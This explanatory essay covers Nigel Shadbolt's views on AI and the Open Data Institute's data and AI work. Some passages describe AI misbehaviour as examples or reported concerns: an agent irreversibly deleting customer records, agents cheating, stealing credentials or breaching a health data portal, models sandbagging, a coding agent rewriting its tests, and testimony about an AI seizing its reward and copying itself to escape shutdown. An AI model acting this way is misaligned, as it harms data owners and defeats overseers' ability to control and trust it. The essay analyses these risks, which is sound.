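# Nigel Shadbolt's views on artificial intelligence and their influence on the Open Data Institute

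## Nigel Shadbolt, the Open Data Institute and the view of AI as a tool

Sir Nigel Shadbolt (born 1956) is a British computer scientist who has worked on artificial intelligence (AI) since the late 1970s. In 2012 he and Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, founded the Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit company in London that advises governments and businesses on using data. He is now its Executive Chair. With Roger Hampson, an economist and former council chief executive, he has written two books on AI for general readers, *The Digital Ape* (2018) and *As If Human* (2024). Shadbolt regards AI as the newest of the tools people use to extend their abilities. He worries about dangers from the people who build, own and deploy the machines, and from their control over data. The institute also works on data, which raises the question of how far his ideas explain its work on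 AI.

### Career

Shadbolt reached AI through the study of the mind. He took a degree in philosophy and psychology at Newcastle, where the moral philosopher Mary Midgley taught him. In an oral history by Sinfield (2017), *Sir Nigel Shadbolt*, he credited Midgley with making him think about the limits of science and the ethical questions researchers should ask of their own work. In 1978 he went to Edinburgh, which then had Europe's only department of AI, for a doctorate on how people organise a conversation and whether a program could do the same. The field was out of favour. A report by Sir James Lighthill had concluded that it had no future, and the department was at real risk of closing.

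Shadbolt joined the psychology department at Nottingham in 1983 and became a professor there in 1992, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Professor Nigel Shadbolt*. He worked on knowledge-based systems, or expert systems, which are programs that hold the facts and rules a human specialist works by. Researchers first had to get this knowledge from the specialists. In 2000 he moved to Southampton and applied the idea to the Web. He and Berners-Lee began working on the Semantic Web, a scheme for labelling web pages so that a program can, for instance, identify a heading as the name of a conference. By 2006 they and several colleagues were promoting "web science", the study of the Web as a social system as well as a piece of engineering.

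Over lunch, Prime Minister Gordon Brown asked Berners-Lee how Britain could make best use of the Web, and Berners-Lee told him to put the government's data on it. Brown appointed Berners-Lee and Shadbolt as information advisers in 2009. Their site, data.gov.uk, opened in January 2010 with about 300 datasets and held some 40,000 by 2017. In November 2011 the government promised them £10 million to found the ODI, arguing that public data would create economic value as well as better services.

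Shadbolt joined the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the Prime Minister and Cabinet, in 2025. That November he became chair of AI@Oxford Research. His duties include coordinating AI research across the university and preparing large funding bids, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed Chair of AI@Oxford Research* (2025). He is no longer Principal of Jesus College, Oxford. The University of Oxford's *Jesus College, Oxford announces the appointment of a new Principal* (2025) named Lindsay Skoll as his successor from 1 August 2026, and the Open Data Institute's *Sir Nigel Shadbolt in conversation*, a notice for an event in November 2026, describes the post as a past one. Many pages, including the institute's own profile of him, still list him as Principal.

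### The institute and its vocabulary

The ODI is a company limited by guarantee, so it has no shareholders, and it puts any surplus back into its work. It earns money from consultancy, research, training, partnerships and membership fees, and receives grants from governments and philanthropic bodies. It reports operating costs of about £7 million and a membership of over 600 organisations.

A board chaired by Shadbolt controls the company. Berners-Lee sits on it as President and Louise Burke as Chief Executive, and the remaining members are non-executive directors. The board sets strategy, raises funds and approves the budget, while an executive team handles daily management. The Open Data Institute's *Governance statement* also gives the board the power to hire executives. The board holds these powers jointly, so Shadbolt shares his formal influence over strategy, money and appointments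 with the other members, including Hampson, a director since 2012. Shadbolt and Hampson wrote *The Digital Ape* together, so the book's ideas could easily have reached the institute through them, though their board membership does not prove that this happened.

Open data is data that anyone may use, change and share for any purpose. In one example Shadbolt gave Sinfield, an adviser whose friend had died in a cycling accident in London wondered whether anyone kept a map of where such accidents happened. The transport department had the information in a spreadsheet. Officials published it, and within days developers had built an app that steered cyclists around the blackspots.

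The institute places open data at one end of a "data spectrum" that runs from closed through shared to open. Closed data, such as a company's employment contracts, stays inside the organisation. Shared data is available to particular people for particular purposes. Gavin Starks, then the institute's chief executive, gave the example in The Independent's *Open data* of a patient letting a doctor see a health record. Starks later explained on dgen that the spectrum reduces a muddled debate to one question, "can I use the data?" The answer depends on permission, not on the size of the data or whether it came from a business or a ministry. When the accident spreadsheet was published, its figures stayed the same and only the permission changed. Shadbolt did not want all data to be open; he told Sinfield that personal and security information must stay private.

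Narrow AI is a system that does one task or a small family of tasks, however well. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Shadbolt uses the term, is a system that can move reflectively across very different tasks and contexts. In *Sir Nigel Shadbolt* (2018), an interview with New Zealand's public broadcaster RNZ, he acknowledged that devices such as Amazon's Alexa guess people's preferences well, but said this was nothing compared with "the breadth of general intelligence as we move from one task to another".

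### The argument of *The Digital Ape*

The title of Shadbolt and Hampson's *The Digital Ape* echoes *The Naked Ape* (1967), in which the zoologist Desmond Morris described human beings as one primate among others. Shadbolt and Hampson also treat humans as primates, but include the tools they use in the description.

Their argument starts with stone tools, which human ancestors made long before *Homo sapiens* existed. Shadbolt told Thought Economics that toolmaking "shaped our neurology and musculature", and that people made technology and "it made us". This would have happened through natural selection, as hands and brains better suited to tools gave their owners an advantage and spread. The order of events in the fossil record fits. New York Journal of Books' *The Artificial Ape*, a review of a different book on the same theme, dates the first tools to about 2.5 million years ago and the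 faster growth of skulls to some time after 2 million years ago, so the first tools cannot have required large brains. The dates alone do not show whether the tools caused the growth.

Their account then extends to digital devices. Holding up his phone in the same interview, Shadbolt called it "the hand-axe of the modern era". The comparison is apt as a description of what a phone does for its owner, since both objects let people do what they could not do with bare hands or unaided memory. It is weaker as evolutionary history. The archaeologist Deborah Barsky told Ritch-Frel (2022), in *Human Prehistory*, that the hand axe appeared in Africa about 1.75 million years ago and that its makers kept reproducing the same shape for more than a million and a half years. Their bodies had tens of thousands of generations to adapt to it. By Shadbolt's own figure, computing power for a given price has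 doubled every 15 months for four decades, an increase of about four billion times within one working life. Natural selection cannot keep up with that. Phones change habits, attention and what a brain learns in a lifetime, and each generation has to learn it again.

Shadbolt himself points out another difference from the hand axe, which had one user. A phone, he told RNZ, is also "a fantastic way of collecting information about you", so it extends the reach of the company that gathers the information as well as that of the person who carries the phone.

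If devices continue the history of tools, people live with them as extensions of themselves, and the right aim for AI is augmentation, which means using machines to extend people's abilities rather than replace them. Shadbolt expects AI to transform medicine and science by "augmenting our intellect", with people still making the decisions. He kept to this language when he joined the Council for Science and Technology, describing data and AI as "essential tools in augmenting government" in the University of Oxford's *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt appointed to the UK Government's Council for Science*.

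If the machines have no purposes of their own, the remaining questions are political ones about how people control them and who benefits. The book is less optimistic here. In a passage of *The Digital Ape* quoted by Kirkus Reviews, Shadbolt and Hampson write that "a dozen white American businessmen" dominate AI through private companies "answerable only to themselves". Shadbolt told RNZ that the bargain between the public and those who hold its data was "very skewed". The argument depends on who "we" refers to. The people who made hand axes also used them, but the "we" who control AI may be a few firms. A reader could therefore accept every earlier step and still doubt that humanity in general controls the technology.

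### From the hand axe to the agent

Much of the book's reassurance depends on the inference that people have always mastered their tools and so will master these. Its Indian publisher, Manjul Publishing House, says that people used tools before they were *Homo sapiens* "and will continue to control them". Shadbolt is less sure in the abstract of a talk he gave on the book at the University of Bath, which leaves open whether machines will "evolve so quickly that they either outwit us" or deliver the choices to a small elite.

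He has reason to leave it open, because the book's own account casts doubt on the premise. If toolmaking reshaped early humans, it did so without their choosing it. They controlled each blow of the axe, but not how a million years of axes would change the species. Controlling more dangerous inventions has taken more than individual skill. Shadbolt credits treaties, regimes and outside pressure with averting the worst uses of chemical, biological and nuclear science, but this control was partial and institutions had to work for it.

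The inference is harder to defend for an AI agent, a program that accepts a goal, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan by operating other software, sometimes for hours unsupervised. Suppose a firm tells an agent in the evening to move its customer records to a new system and checks the result the next morning. Overnight the agent reads files, writes and runs code, and works around errors. It finds a thousand records that do not fit the new format and deletes them because that is the quickest way to finish. Someone using a hand axe sees where each blow lands before striking again, and the axe does nothing once it is put down. The agent, by contrast, keeps working while nobody at the firm checks its steps. "The goals of our systems are our goals," Shadbolt told Thought Economics. The goal here was the firm's, but nobody at the firm decided to delete the records.

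Shadbolt and Hampson's partial answer is that humans control "the supply of silicon and aluminum and the power switch". The firm does hold the switch, but a switch is useful only to someone who is watching and can tell that something has gone wrong, and the firm handed the job to an agent to avoid having to watch. Switching the agent off in the morning does not recover what was lost overnight.

A better defence comes from archaeology. Baber (2024), in *Can the things that make us smart outsmart us?*, considers devices that predict what their users want and act on the prediction. Users struggle to know what such a device "intends" and how to step in when they disagree, which feels like a break with the past. Baber nevertheless finds it plausible that people have always responded to tools as if the tools had intentions. If so, old habits might still help up to a point, because treating an agent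 as something with aims is probably a good way to guess what it will do next. But predicting what an agent will do falls short of controlling it, whereas a sailor who thinks of the boat as stubborn can still steer it.

Delegation to other people is a closer precedent than hand tools. Employers have long had to control work they cannot see, and they do it by limiting authority, keeping records, inspecting results and holding someone liable. The firm could have denied its agent permission to delete anything, or required it to ask before any step it could not reverse. But somebody has to take such precautions in advance, and they get harder to design as the agent becomes more capable than the person checking it. The book fairly described its examples, the game-players and voice assistants of its day, as "bad at generalising", but that description no longer fits the best systems of 2026. The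 inference still stands as a demand that people keep control, but the history of hand tools gives little reason to predict that they will.

### Reception

Reviewers mostly accepted the book's reassurance about rebellious machines, and any disagreements were about other things. Kirkus Reviews gave the book a starred review, calling it "calm, deeply informed" and especially good on people's growing personal relationships with devices such as Alexa. Jairaj Singh, in a review for *The Book Review* that appears in EducationWorld as *The Digital Ape*, said the authors "do well to put these fears to rest". Singh ended with their warning against letting only a select few understand and control the technology.

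Johri's review for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, *AI and the human factors*, was much less enthusiastic. Johri agreed that robot uprisings are outlandish but observed that an argument from present evidence leaves the future "up in the air", which is the closest any of the three reviews came to the problem of the agent. Johri also detected "a glimmer of scientism" in the authors' hopes for conscious robots. That charge seems misdirected, because in passages quoted by Singh and Kirkus the authors write that machines "have no selves" and that self-aware ones are a long way off.

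Johri's complaint that the book puts too much emphasis on efficiency is more convincing. The book is enthusiastic about digital assistants that relieve loneliness among old people, for example, but Johri thought them a poor substitute for human company. An assistant that helps an old woman telephone her sister is a tool in Shadbolt's sense, because it extends something she can do. If it chats to her in the sister's place, it has taken over a human role, and the comparison with the hand axe doesn't help us judge whether that is good.

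## Machine intelligence, its dangers and the ethics of machine decisions

Shadbolt's confidence that people will stay in charge rests partly on his doubts about AGI, since a tool that does one job is easier to control than a machine that can do any job. In *From So Simple a Beginning*, published in *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Shadbolt (2022) concluded that AGI was unlikely to arrive "any time soon".

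### The case against early AGI

Much of the essay is a history of AI, which Shadbolt uses to argue that skill at one task did not transfer well to another. IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining 100 to 200 million positions a second, but its makers could not easily adapt it to other tasks. IBM's Watson beat the best human players of the general-knowledge quiz show *Jeopardy*. When IBM applied it to medicine, it produced a set of assistants for routine tasks. Shadbolt compared such systems to species, each adapted to its own niche.

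He also argued that AI systems had no purposes of their own. An animal's goals come from its need to keep its body within certain limits to stay alive, whereas a chess program has no stake in winning. Some researchers hoped to give machines intrinsic goals by building similar self-regulation into them, but Shadbolt treated this as future work.

Shadbolt called grounding "the single largest challenge to realizing AGI". AI systems could find patterns in enormous amounts of data but had little contact with the physical and digital worlds the data described. They also lacked self-awareness. A person has a concept of her own body, mind and history, and can work out what other people want, but Shadbolt wrote that "none of this is in our AI systems at present".

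He added that nobody understands human general intelligence well enough to say what it consists of. This supports his forecast less than it seems to, because evolution produced brains without any understanding of intelligence, and engineers now train networks whose workings they cannot explain. Shadbolt himself called the brain an "existence proof" that self-awareness can arise from layered physical systems. He wrote that his doubts about AGI "cannot be an in-principle embargo", which makes them a forecast that events can test.

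They can test only the factual premises, though, such as whether skill transfers between tasks and whether a system can act effectively in the world. Test scores can't settle whether a machine's purposes are its *own* or whether it is aware of itself, because the answers depend largely on what those words mean.

The premise about transfer is now out of date. In July 2025 a version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and such models now contribute to research mathematics. Google had already adapted Gemini to control robots, which could fold origami and follow instructions in ordinary language. People also use Gemini models to write software and summarise documents. Shadbolt had already noted in the essay that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could be adapted to a wide range of tasks.

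The premise about grounding no longer fully holds. AI agents now operate other software for hours, so the gap between AI and the digital world has largely closed. The gap between AI and the physical world has narrowed, but robots are still clumsier than people at most household jobs. Today's agents pursue goals persistently, but people assign those goals, so Shadbolt can still say that machines have no purposes of their own. His point about self-awareness is as strong as it was in 2022.

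As a forecast about what machines can do, it was wrong within five years. He could defend it by pointing to the word "reflectively" in his definition of AGI. If reflection requires inner experience, no list of achievements will ever show that AGI has arrived. But that defence makes the forecast a claim about the nature of machines instead of their abilities.

Like Shadbolt, Stuart Russell denied that general-purpose AI was close, in *If We Succeed* (2022), an essay in the same issue of *Dædalus*. Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, also expected researchers to move back from deep learning towards logic and probability. In January 2023 Michael Osborne, professor of machine learning at Oxford, told MPs that AI was "very far from human-level intelligence". He said, as an example, that ChatGPT could not work out how to join two pieces of paper with only scissors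 and a sticking plaster (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

### From natural stupidity to loss of control

In his early statements on risk, Shadbolt worried that people would deploy AI systems without thinking through the consequences, which he called "natural stupidity". He told Thought Economics during a public health emergency, apparently the Covid pandemic, that his fear had "never been the machines waking up", as they do in films. His model for doing better was Britain's regulation of fertility treatment, where people debated the ethics of embryology before the science was settled.

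After ChatGPT appeared, Shadbolt emphasised malicious use of AI more than carelessness. In the Royal Academy of Engineering's interview *Professor Sir Nigel Shadbolt FREng FRS*, he said that he feared "misappropriation of AI by bad actors", and that AI was no more open to misuse than any other technology. He said that an "extraordinary amount of doom-mongering" was distracting people from managing the AI they already had. The interview is undated but is probably from 2023 or 2024, as it seems to belong to the Academy's *Engineering Responsible AI* series, which followed ChatGPT's launch and discussed the 2024 elections.

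By October 2026 Shadbolt's list of concerns was longer. *AI ethics should reflect common values of humanity, says UK AI expert* (Shao, 2026) reports three that he described to Xinhua, China's state news agency, at a conference in the Netherlands. The first was misuse, such as cyber-attacks, fraud and biological weapons. The second was that AI systems might pursue their assigned goals in unexpected ways. They might cheat, hack into other systems or "obtain credentials in ways their developers had not anticipated". Shao linked this to a reported incident in June, when an OpenAI agent breached a data portal connected to Australia's public healthcare system. The third was that advanced AI might become difficult to control. In Shao's paraphrase, Shadbolt was still not primarily focused on existential risk from superintelligence, but he wanted researchers to keep examining recursive self-improvement,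 in which AI systems build ever more capable versions of themselves.

The concern about unexpected behaviour is a real change. An agent may steal a password to finish an ordinary task even when nobody intends harm, so keeping AI away from bad actors would not prevent the theft. Shadbolt could fairly call this "natural stupidity", since somebody set the goal badly or gave the agent too much freedom, but the phrase would then cover most of what the "doom-mongers" were worried about.

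Russell had made their case in 2022. Engineers usually build AI by fixing an objective and leaving the machine to find the best way of achieving it. This is harmless in a board game, where winning is the whole objective. Outside games, people cannot write down everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they leave out. Russell concluded that catastrophe requires only "a highly competent machine" and people who specify their preferences imperfectly, with "no need to posit some form of emergent consciousness".

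Osborne told the MPs a story that illustrates the same point on a small scale. In Paris in 1908, a dog pulled a drowning child from the Seine and was given a steak as a reward. More rescues followed, until an investigation found that the dog was pushing children into the river. Michael Cohen, a doctoral researcher who testified beside him, compared training advanced AI to training a bear. A trainer can teach a dog by handing out treats, but a bear will probably just take the bag. Cohen argued that an AI much more capable than its trainers could likewise seize control of its own reward and then defend it with all the resources it could get. Such a system, he said, "could kill everyone". When an MP suggested pulling the plug, Cohen replied that a clever system would avoid raising suspicion until it had copied itself to another machine.

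Two premises of Shadbolt's *Dædalus* essay are that machines have no self-awareness and no purposes of their own. If this argument is right, such machines can still do great harm in pursuit of a purpose somebody gave them. The argument does not show that a disaster is likely. It depends on machines outwitting their makers in every area, and Cohen himself confined the danger to systems that make long-term plans, excluding those that only predict or imitate. One of the MPs, Stephen Metcalfe, thought the scenario unrealistic, while Osborne thought it realistic but found it hard to say when it might happen.

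By 2026 Shadbolt had accepted the mechanism and disagreed mainly about priorities. He asked Shao how anyone could be confident that a model would not end up "cheating, lying or pretending to be less capable than it is". The last is close to Cohen's worry, because a system that hides what it can do will pass its safety tests.

Shadbolt and Russell also propose different remedies. Shadbolt wants developers to encode values in AI systems, and hopes that utilitarian, rule-based and Confucian traditions overlap enough to supply a common set. Russell would rather build machines that aim to do what people want but are unsure what that is, so that they have to learn it from people's behaviour. If its owner reaches for the off switch, such a machine can take this as evidence that its plan is bad, so it has a reason to let itself be switched off. A machine certain of its objective would treat the owner's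 action only as an obstacle. The two approaches could work together, but encoding values alone would not solve Russell's original problem, that people are bad at writing down everything they care about.

### The as-if principle

Shadbolt and Hampson's second book, *As if human* (2024), is about systems that already make decisions. They argue that AI systems have no feelings, sensations or versatile general intelligence, but that people should assess the systems' decisions as if a human being had made them. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, quotes their reason, which is that people must judge the output of complex algorithms "as if they embodied moral agency" to keep anyone accountable.

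The as-if principle sets a standard for judging a machine's decisions without claiming that the machine is a moral agent, able to understand reasons and deserve blame. If a bank clerk would be wrong to refuse a loan because of the applicant's religion, a program's refusal on the same ground is equally wrong. The program need not be blamed, but the bank must answer for the refusal and cannot excuse itself by saying that a computer has no prejudices.

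The book closes with seven "proverbs", which in paraphrase run as follows:

1. A thing should be honest about what it is, and live up to the description.
2. AI should treat people with respect.
3. An AI is ethical only if it carries the best human values.
4. People should be able to see how an AI works and hold it to account.
5. Anyone who wants a human judge has a right to one.
6. Many people should take part in decisions that affect many people.
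7. Private interests must not settle humanity's future behind closed doors.

Shadbolt had been thinking about the ideas behind several of these proverbs for years. He told Thought Economics that it made more sense to expect machines on the telephone to "say what they are" than to train people to spot them. The proverbs are easy to agree with, but their value depends on what they rule out in particular cases.

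### A bail score

In 2022, Shadbolt listed bail and sentencing among the existing uses of AI, and asked whether anyone could be sure the results were fair and proportionate. Suppose police arrest a man for burglary. A program compares his record with those of past defendants and scores his "risk of reoffending" at 8 out of 10, and the court must decide whether to hold him until trial.

The proverb about honesty applies to the label "high-risk". Suppose police rearrested 45 of every 100 past defendants who scored 8. Most of that group were not rearrested. The program has also estimated the chance of arrest, which differs from the chance of a crime because some offenders escape and some innocent people are arrested. A probation officer who knew all this and told the court only that a defendant was high-risk would mislead it. Judged as if human, the score misleads the court in the same way.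 An honest version would state that 45 in 100 such defendants were rearrested.

Accountability is harder to secure. The man's file might include a missed court date that belongs to somebody else with his name. If the program follows written rules, his lawyer can find the rule that used the date and challenge it. Shadbolt gives a medical example of such a system, in which a white blood cell count below 2,500 counts as low and a doctor who disagrees can see exactly what to dispute. A deep neural network spreads its reasoning over layers of numerical weights, so there may be no single rule to challenge.

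Shadbolt told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in February 2023 that people must demand systems that reveal more of how they reach their output (*Oral evidence*, 2023). He called the common conclusion that courts and patients will have to live with black boxes "a counsel of despair". Pressed on whether anyone could understand everything in the machine, he conceded that large models are statistical and will always be somewhat indeterminate. He therefore wanted researchers outside the big companies to be able to test them hard, and pointed to the testing of aircraft software. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton who appeared with him, said that people cannot always explain their own decisions either, and suggested auditing systems that are hard to explain.

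An audit can show how often the program is wrong, and whether it is wrong more often about one group than another. But to discover that his file contains another man's missed court date, the man in custody needs an explanation of what went into his own score. A court that offers only audited accuracy has therefore not met the fourth proverb.

An explanation may also fail to persuade the person who receives it. Shadbolt helped to study this in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), which compared four kinds of explanation for invented cases in which a computer turned someone down, for instance for a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance. One listed how much each factor had counted, and another stated what would have had to be different for the person to succeed. A third described a similar past case, and the last gave success rates for people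 of the same age, sex or income.

Nineteen people discussed the cases in a laboratory. Another 325 people each saw one kind of explanation or none online, and the kind they saw made little difference to how fair they thought the decisions were. A further 65 people saw all four kinds side by side, and they judged decisions explained by a similar case to be the least fair. The difference was most consistent when compared with explanations of what would have changed the result. One laboratory participant objected that "Joel performed badly" was no reason to expect the same of Jing.

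The study measured perceived fairness, not actual fairness. Its cases were also hypothetical, so no participant's loan or liberty was at stake. Even so, the results suggest that a legal duty to explain decisions may not be enough. Most defendants will see only one explanation and have nothing to compare it with, so a court could choose a poor kind of explanation without receiving complaints.

A judge who signs whatever the program recommends does not satisfy the man's right to a human judge. Osborne had warned the MPs about "a human dummy rubber-stamping decisions made by an AI", and he wanted human supervision of any algorithm used for parole. To satisfy the right, the judge must have time to hear the man, must see the basis of the score and must be free to depart from it.

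### Objections

The as-if principle could encourage a confusion that Shadbolt and Hampson want to prevent. People already treat chatbots as friends or lovers, and Ethics Unwrapped describes the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, who became convinced that one of the company's systems was sentient. In the 2018 study, a participant called the computer "rude". But these people saw a person in the machine without the help of any philosophical principle. Shadbolt and Hampson apply the judgement to the machine's output, and their proverb on honesty would require the machine to state that it is a machine. This works well for a bail score, because people are unlikely to become attached to one. A chatbot companion, however, produces a stream of apparently personal remarks, and a user who judges each one as if a human had made it will find it hard to remember that it came from a machine.

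A more practical worry is that firms could use the machine to avoid blame. If the public learns to say that the algorithm acted wrongly, the company that sold it may escape responsibility. Another participant in the study by Binns and colleagues saw the flaw in blaming the algorithm, saying that you cannot really judge a computer "if you tell it to do something and it just does it". That raises the question of who told it. The as-if principle can establish that a decision was wrong, but not who should pay or apologise. For the bail score, the candidates include the firm that built the program, the authority that bought it and the judge who relied on it. The fourth proverb makes AI accountable to humans but does not specify which ones must answer for it, and only law or contract can fill that gap. With such rules in place, the principle makes it harder for firms to escape responsibility, because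 they can no longer use "the computer did it" as an excuse.

The hardest objection is that human judges can be worse. They get tired, they have prejudices, and, as Hall observed, they cannot always explain their decisions. But the third proverb requires the best human values, so "as if human" sets a higher standard than matching the average judge. A biased score is unacceptable even if a biased judge would have agreed with it.

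The right to a human judge is harder to defend. Suppose a court tested the bail program and its judges on the same past cases, and the program made fewer mistakes about every group. A defendant who insisted on a human would be choosing the less accurate decision-maker. Shadbolt and Hampson can reply that he is entitled to a hearing from someone who can understand him and must answer to him. That is a serious reason, and it would justify keeping the right even if decisions were somewhat less accurate. But the extra mistakes would also harm others, including the victims of people whom judges wrongly release, and the proverb can't be used to determine how much accuracy is too much to give up.

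## Data as the raw material of AI, and the institute's AI programme

A bail program scores a defendant by comparing him with people in past records, so some of its errors come from those records. Shadbolt stressed this kind of dependence on data in evidence to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee on 22 February 2023. Following questions about algorithms, he told the MPs that their "feedstock—their absolute requirement—is data". Asked at the end for his top recommendation, he named data literacy and told the government not to forget the "data ecosystem", meaning the datasets, standards, rules, organisations and people that data passes through.

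### The feedstock argument

A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, so its predictions depend on what that text contains. Shadbolt said that half of the training data for Google's PaLM model came from social media, because people post so much there and in so many languages. Such text is plentiful, but it may not be accurate or typical of how most people think.

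Better sources would not remove the problem, because "all data is collected with a purpose in mind", and that purpose limits what the collector samples. Shadbolt cited *Invisible Women*, Caroline Criado-Perez's book on data that leaves women out, and mentioned the mannequins used in car testing. If engineers crash cars with dummies built like men, their measurements may be accurate for men, but a program that learns car safety from those measurements will serve women worse, even if its code contains no bias. Shadbolt added that bias can also come from the people who design an algorithm and from how others use it.

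Phone apps send out data about their users, and Shadbolt said that encryption makes it very hard for outsiders to know where the data goes. He liked the idea of a rule against hiding its destination unless there is an overriding security reason. He wanted as much data as possible to be open, but he also praised OpenSAFELY, a system that lets researchers study NHS patient records without giving them the records. Researchers submit their analysis to be run on the records behind the health service's firewalls, and they get back only anonymised results.

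Shadbolt concluded that anyone who wants to govern AI must govern data. The argument works because data affects what an AI system does. AI's need for data would not be enough to prove the conclusion, since AI also needs electricity, but electricity affects only whether a system runs, and regulating it would not be expected to correct a biased model.

It also faces a practical difficulty, raised at the same hearing. The MP Dawn Butler wanted biased health data cleaned up before the NHS built AI on it. Wendy Hall answered that anyone who tried to clean up the whole system first "would wait forever". Shadbolt agreed with Butler that AI made the problem more urgent, but he did not say whether cleaning the data or building the AI should come first.

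### Synthetic data, computing power and reinforcement learning

Shadbolt told the Royal Academy of Engineering that AI systems had already taken in so much of the available information that it was unclear what to train them on next. They might be trained on synthetic data generated by another AI, and he asked when such information would become "so derivative that it stops being fit for purpose". The Open Data Institute (2023) raised the same concern that December, using its usual name, "model collapse".

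A small calculation shows how collapse could happen. Suppose one sentence in 1,000 in a collection of human writing mentions a certain rare disease. A model that imitates the collection perfectly writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. In that case, the successor's training data contains nothing about the disease, and neither does that of any later model trained only on the successor's writing. Real collections are vastly larger, but they also contain much rarer facts, and those are lost first.

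The loss depends on each model being trained only on the previous model's output. If developers keep the human sentences in the training data, the disease appears there in every round. Developers can also check a model's output before training the next model on it. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times while a separate checker keeps only the correct solutions. The next model then learns from a better collection than the first could have produced alone.

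Reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and receives a reward for success, takes this further, and developers now rely on it heavily. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human from the rules alone, by playing against itself. If Shadbolt counted those games as data, his "absolute requirement" would hold for every system that learns. But the games involved no incomplete surveys and no people whose privacy needed protecting, so they give little reason to govern a data ecosystem.

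Shadbolt told the MPs that large language models exist because of computing power as well as data, and he worried that university researchers could not get enough computing power. Better models can also get more out of the same kind of material. The government's developers raised the accuracy score of GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions using official guidance, from 76% to 90%. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) attributes the improvement to their data scientists and advances in the underlying models.

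The argument that data is the feedstock of AI is strongest for facts about the world. A program needs only the rules to practise chess, but it can't discover this year's rate of child benefit through practice, so someone has to record and publish it.

Shadbolt's point about purposes applies to more than data. If a coding agent earns a reward whenever its program passes the tests, it may learn to rewrite the tests. An inspector could read every document in the agent's training data and find nothing wrong, because the fault is in the reward. Governing data is still necessary for many uses of AI, but inspectors now need to see the tasks and rewards too.

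### The strategy and the programme

In *The ODI five year strategy 2023–2028* (2023), the Open Data Institute described generative AI as "driven by data" and said that developers must make sure their data is fit for its function. Yet none of the strategy's six guiding principles mentions AI. They concern data infrastructure, trust, inequality and skills, and the strategy presents AI as one more reason to care about them.

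The Open Data Institute started a dedicated AI programme in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT appeared. Engineers already used the term "data-centric AI" to mean improving a system through its data as well as its model. The institute widened the term to cover the standards, practices and communities around the data. It wanted publishers to make data ready for AI, smaller firms and researchers to have access to it, and developers to use it responsibly. One of its complaints was that many AI datasets are small, synthetic or unrepresentative, so models do well on the available data and worse on real problems.

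As part of its AI programme, the Open Data Institute also asked for the UK's expected AI bill to treat data as prominently as models, with clear reporting on the data used in AI. The request followed an October 2024 meeting of 45 civil servants, academics and others.

### What models knew of British government data

In a 2025 report, the institute examined whether the UK government was supplying AI with useful data. Its researchers ran two tests. The first was an ablation study, which measures how much a model depends on a source by removing it. Retraining a large model without government websites would have been very expensive, so they used "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model to behave as if it had never been trained on those sites. They then tested the model on citizen queries, the questions people ask about matters such as benefits. The websites were important to its answers, though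 more so for some subjects than others.

In the second test, the researchers checked whether language models knew the information in datasets on data.gov.uk, the portal that Shadbolt and Berners-Lee had helped to create. They concluded that the portal, unlike the government's websites, was not an important source for AI. One likely reason is that a page on the portal usually describes a dataset and links to it, so a model can learn from the page without seeing the data.

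Both tests are imperfect. Unlearning can damage what a model learned from other sites on the same subject, which would make the government's pages look more important than they are. It can also leave traces of those pages behind, which would make them look less important. In the second test, which measures recall, a wrong answer does not prove that the dataset was missing from the model's training data, because models do not retain most of the individual figures they are trained on. This test is also of little use for judging an assistant that can look the figure up.

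Such an assistant still has to find the data and make sense of it. *UK public data 'not yet usable' for AI* (Horton, 2026) reported that the institute had built a prototype of the government's planned National Data Library in 2026, with more than 100,000 public datasets. In one trial, an AI agent combined official data on electric-vehicle charging with records of parliamentary debates and wrote a short report on rural business opportunities in under a minute. But many official datasets were hard for both people and AI systems to use, according to The Stack's *Why AI agents are ignoring government data*. When the government relaunched data.gov.uk as the National Data Library, the minister Ian Murray acknowledged to O'Malley that the portal was "a bit of a mess" and said that fixing broken links was part of the first stage of the work (*We finally (sort of) know what the National Data Library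 is*).

The Open Data Institute recommended in 2025 that the government make its data AI-ready and invest in language models tailored and audited for public questions. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a set of more than 22,000 questions and answers drawn from GOV.UK and used it in a larger test of 11 models. The models performed about equally well, whether large or small, open or closed, but the quality of their answers varied widely. The Open Data Institute concluded that the worst answers undermined trust.

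The questions and answers in that set are synthetic. This is less risky than the closed loop Shadbolt feared, because each answer comes from a page of official guidance and anyone can check it against that page. But if a mistake went unnoticed, a model that answered correctly would still be marked down.

### Making a dataset AI-ready

AI-ready data has a format, description, quality and terms of use that let AI developers find it and use it reliably. *An actionable framework for AI-ready data* (Majithia, Carey-Wilson and colleagues, 2026) sets out 13 criteria for such data, based on earlier research, the institute's experience and interviews with five experts. Shadbolt was one of the paper's four authors.

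They tried the criteria on Re-LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion captioned images. Its predecessor, LAION-5B, was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Researchers later found illegal material in LAION-5B, and LAION, the non-profit that made it, withdrew it and published a cleaned version in 2024.

| Criterion | What the publisher should do | Re-LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|
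| Standards | Use recognised codes and units | Met |
| Consistency | Use the same label for the same thing | Met |
| Imbalance | Let users see which groups or sources dominate | Met |
| Privacy | Remove or disguise personal details | Not met |
| File format | Supply files that suit machine learning | Met |
| Machine-readable description | Describe the data in a form software can read | Partly met |
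| Attached description | Deliver the description with the data | Not met |
| Technical details | Give size, structure, summary figures and known flaws | Partly met |
| Origin and history | Record who collected the data, how, and what has changed | Partly met |
| Legal and social terms | State the licence and any limits on use | Met |
| Portal | Let people search and preview the data | Met |
| Programmatic access | Let software request the data directly | Met |
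| Version control | Keep track of every change | Met |

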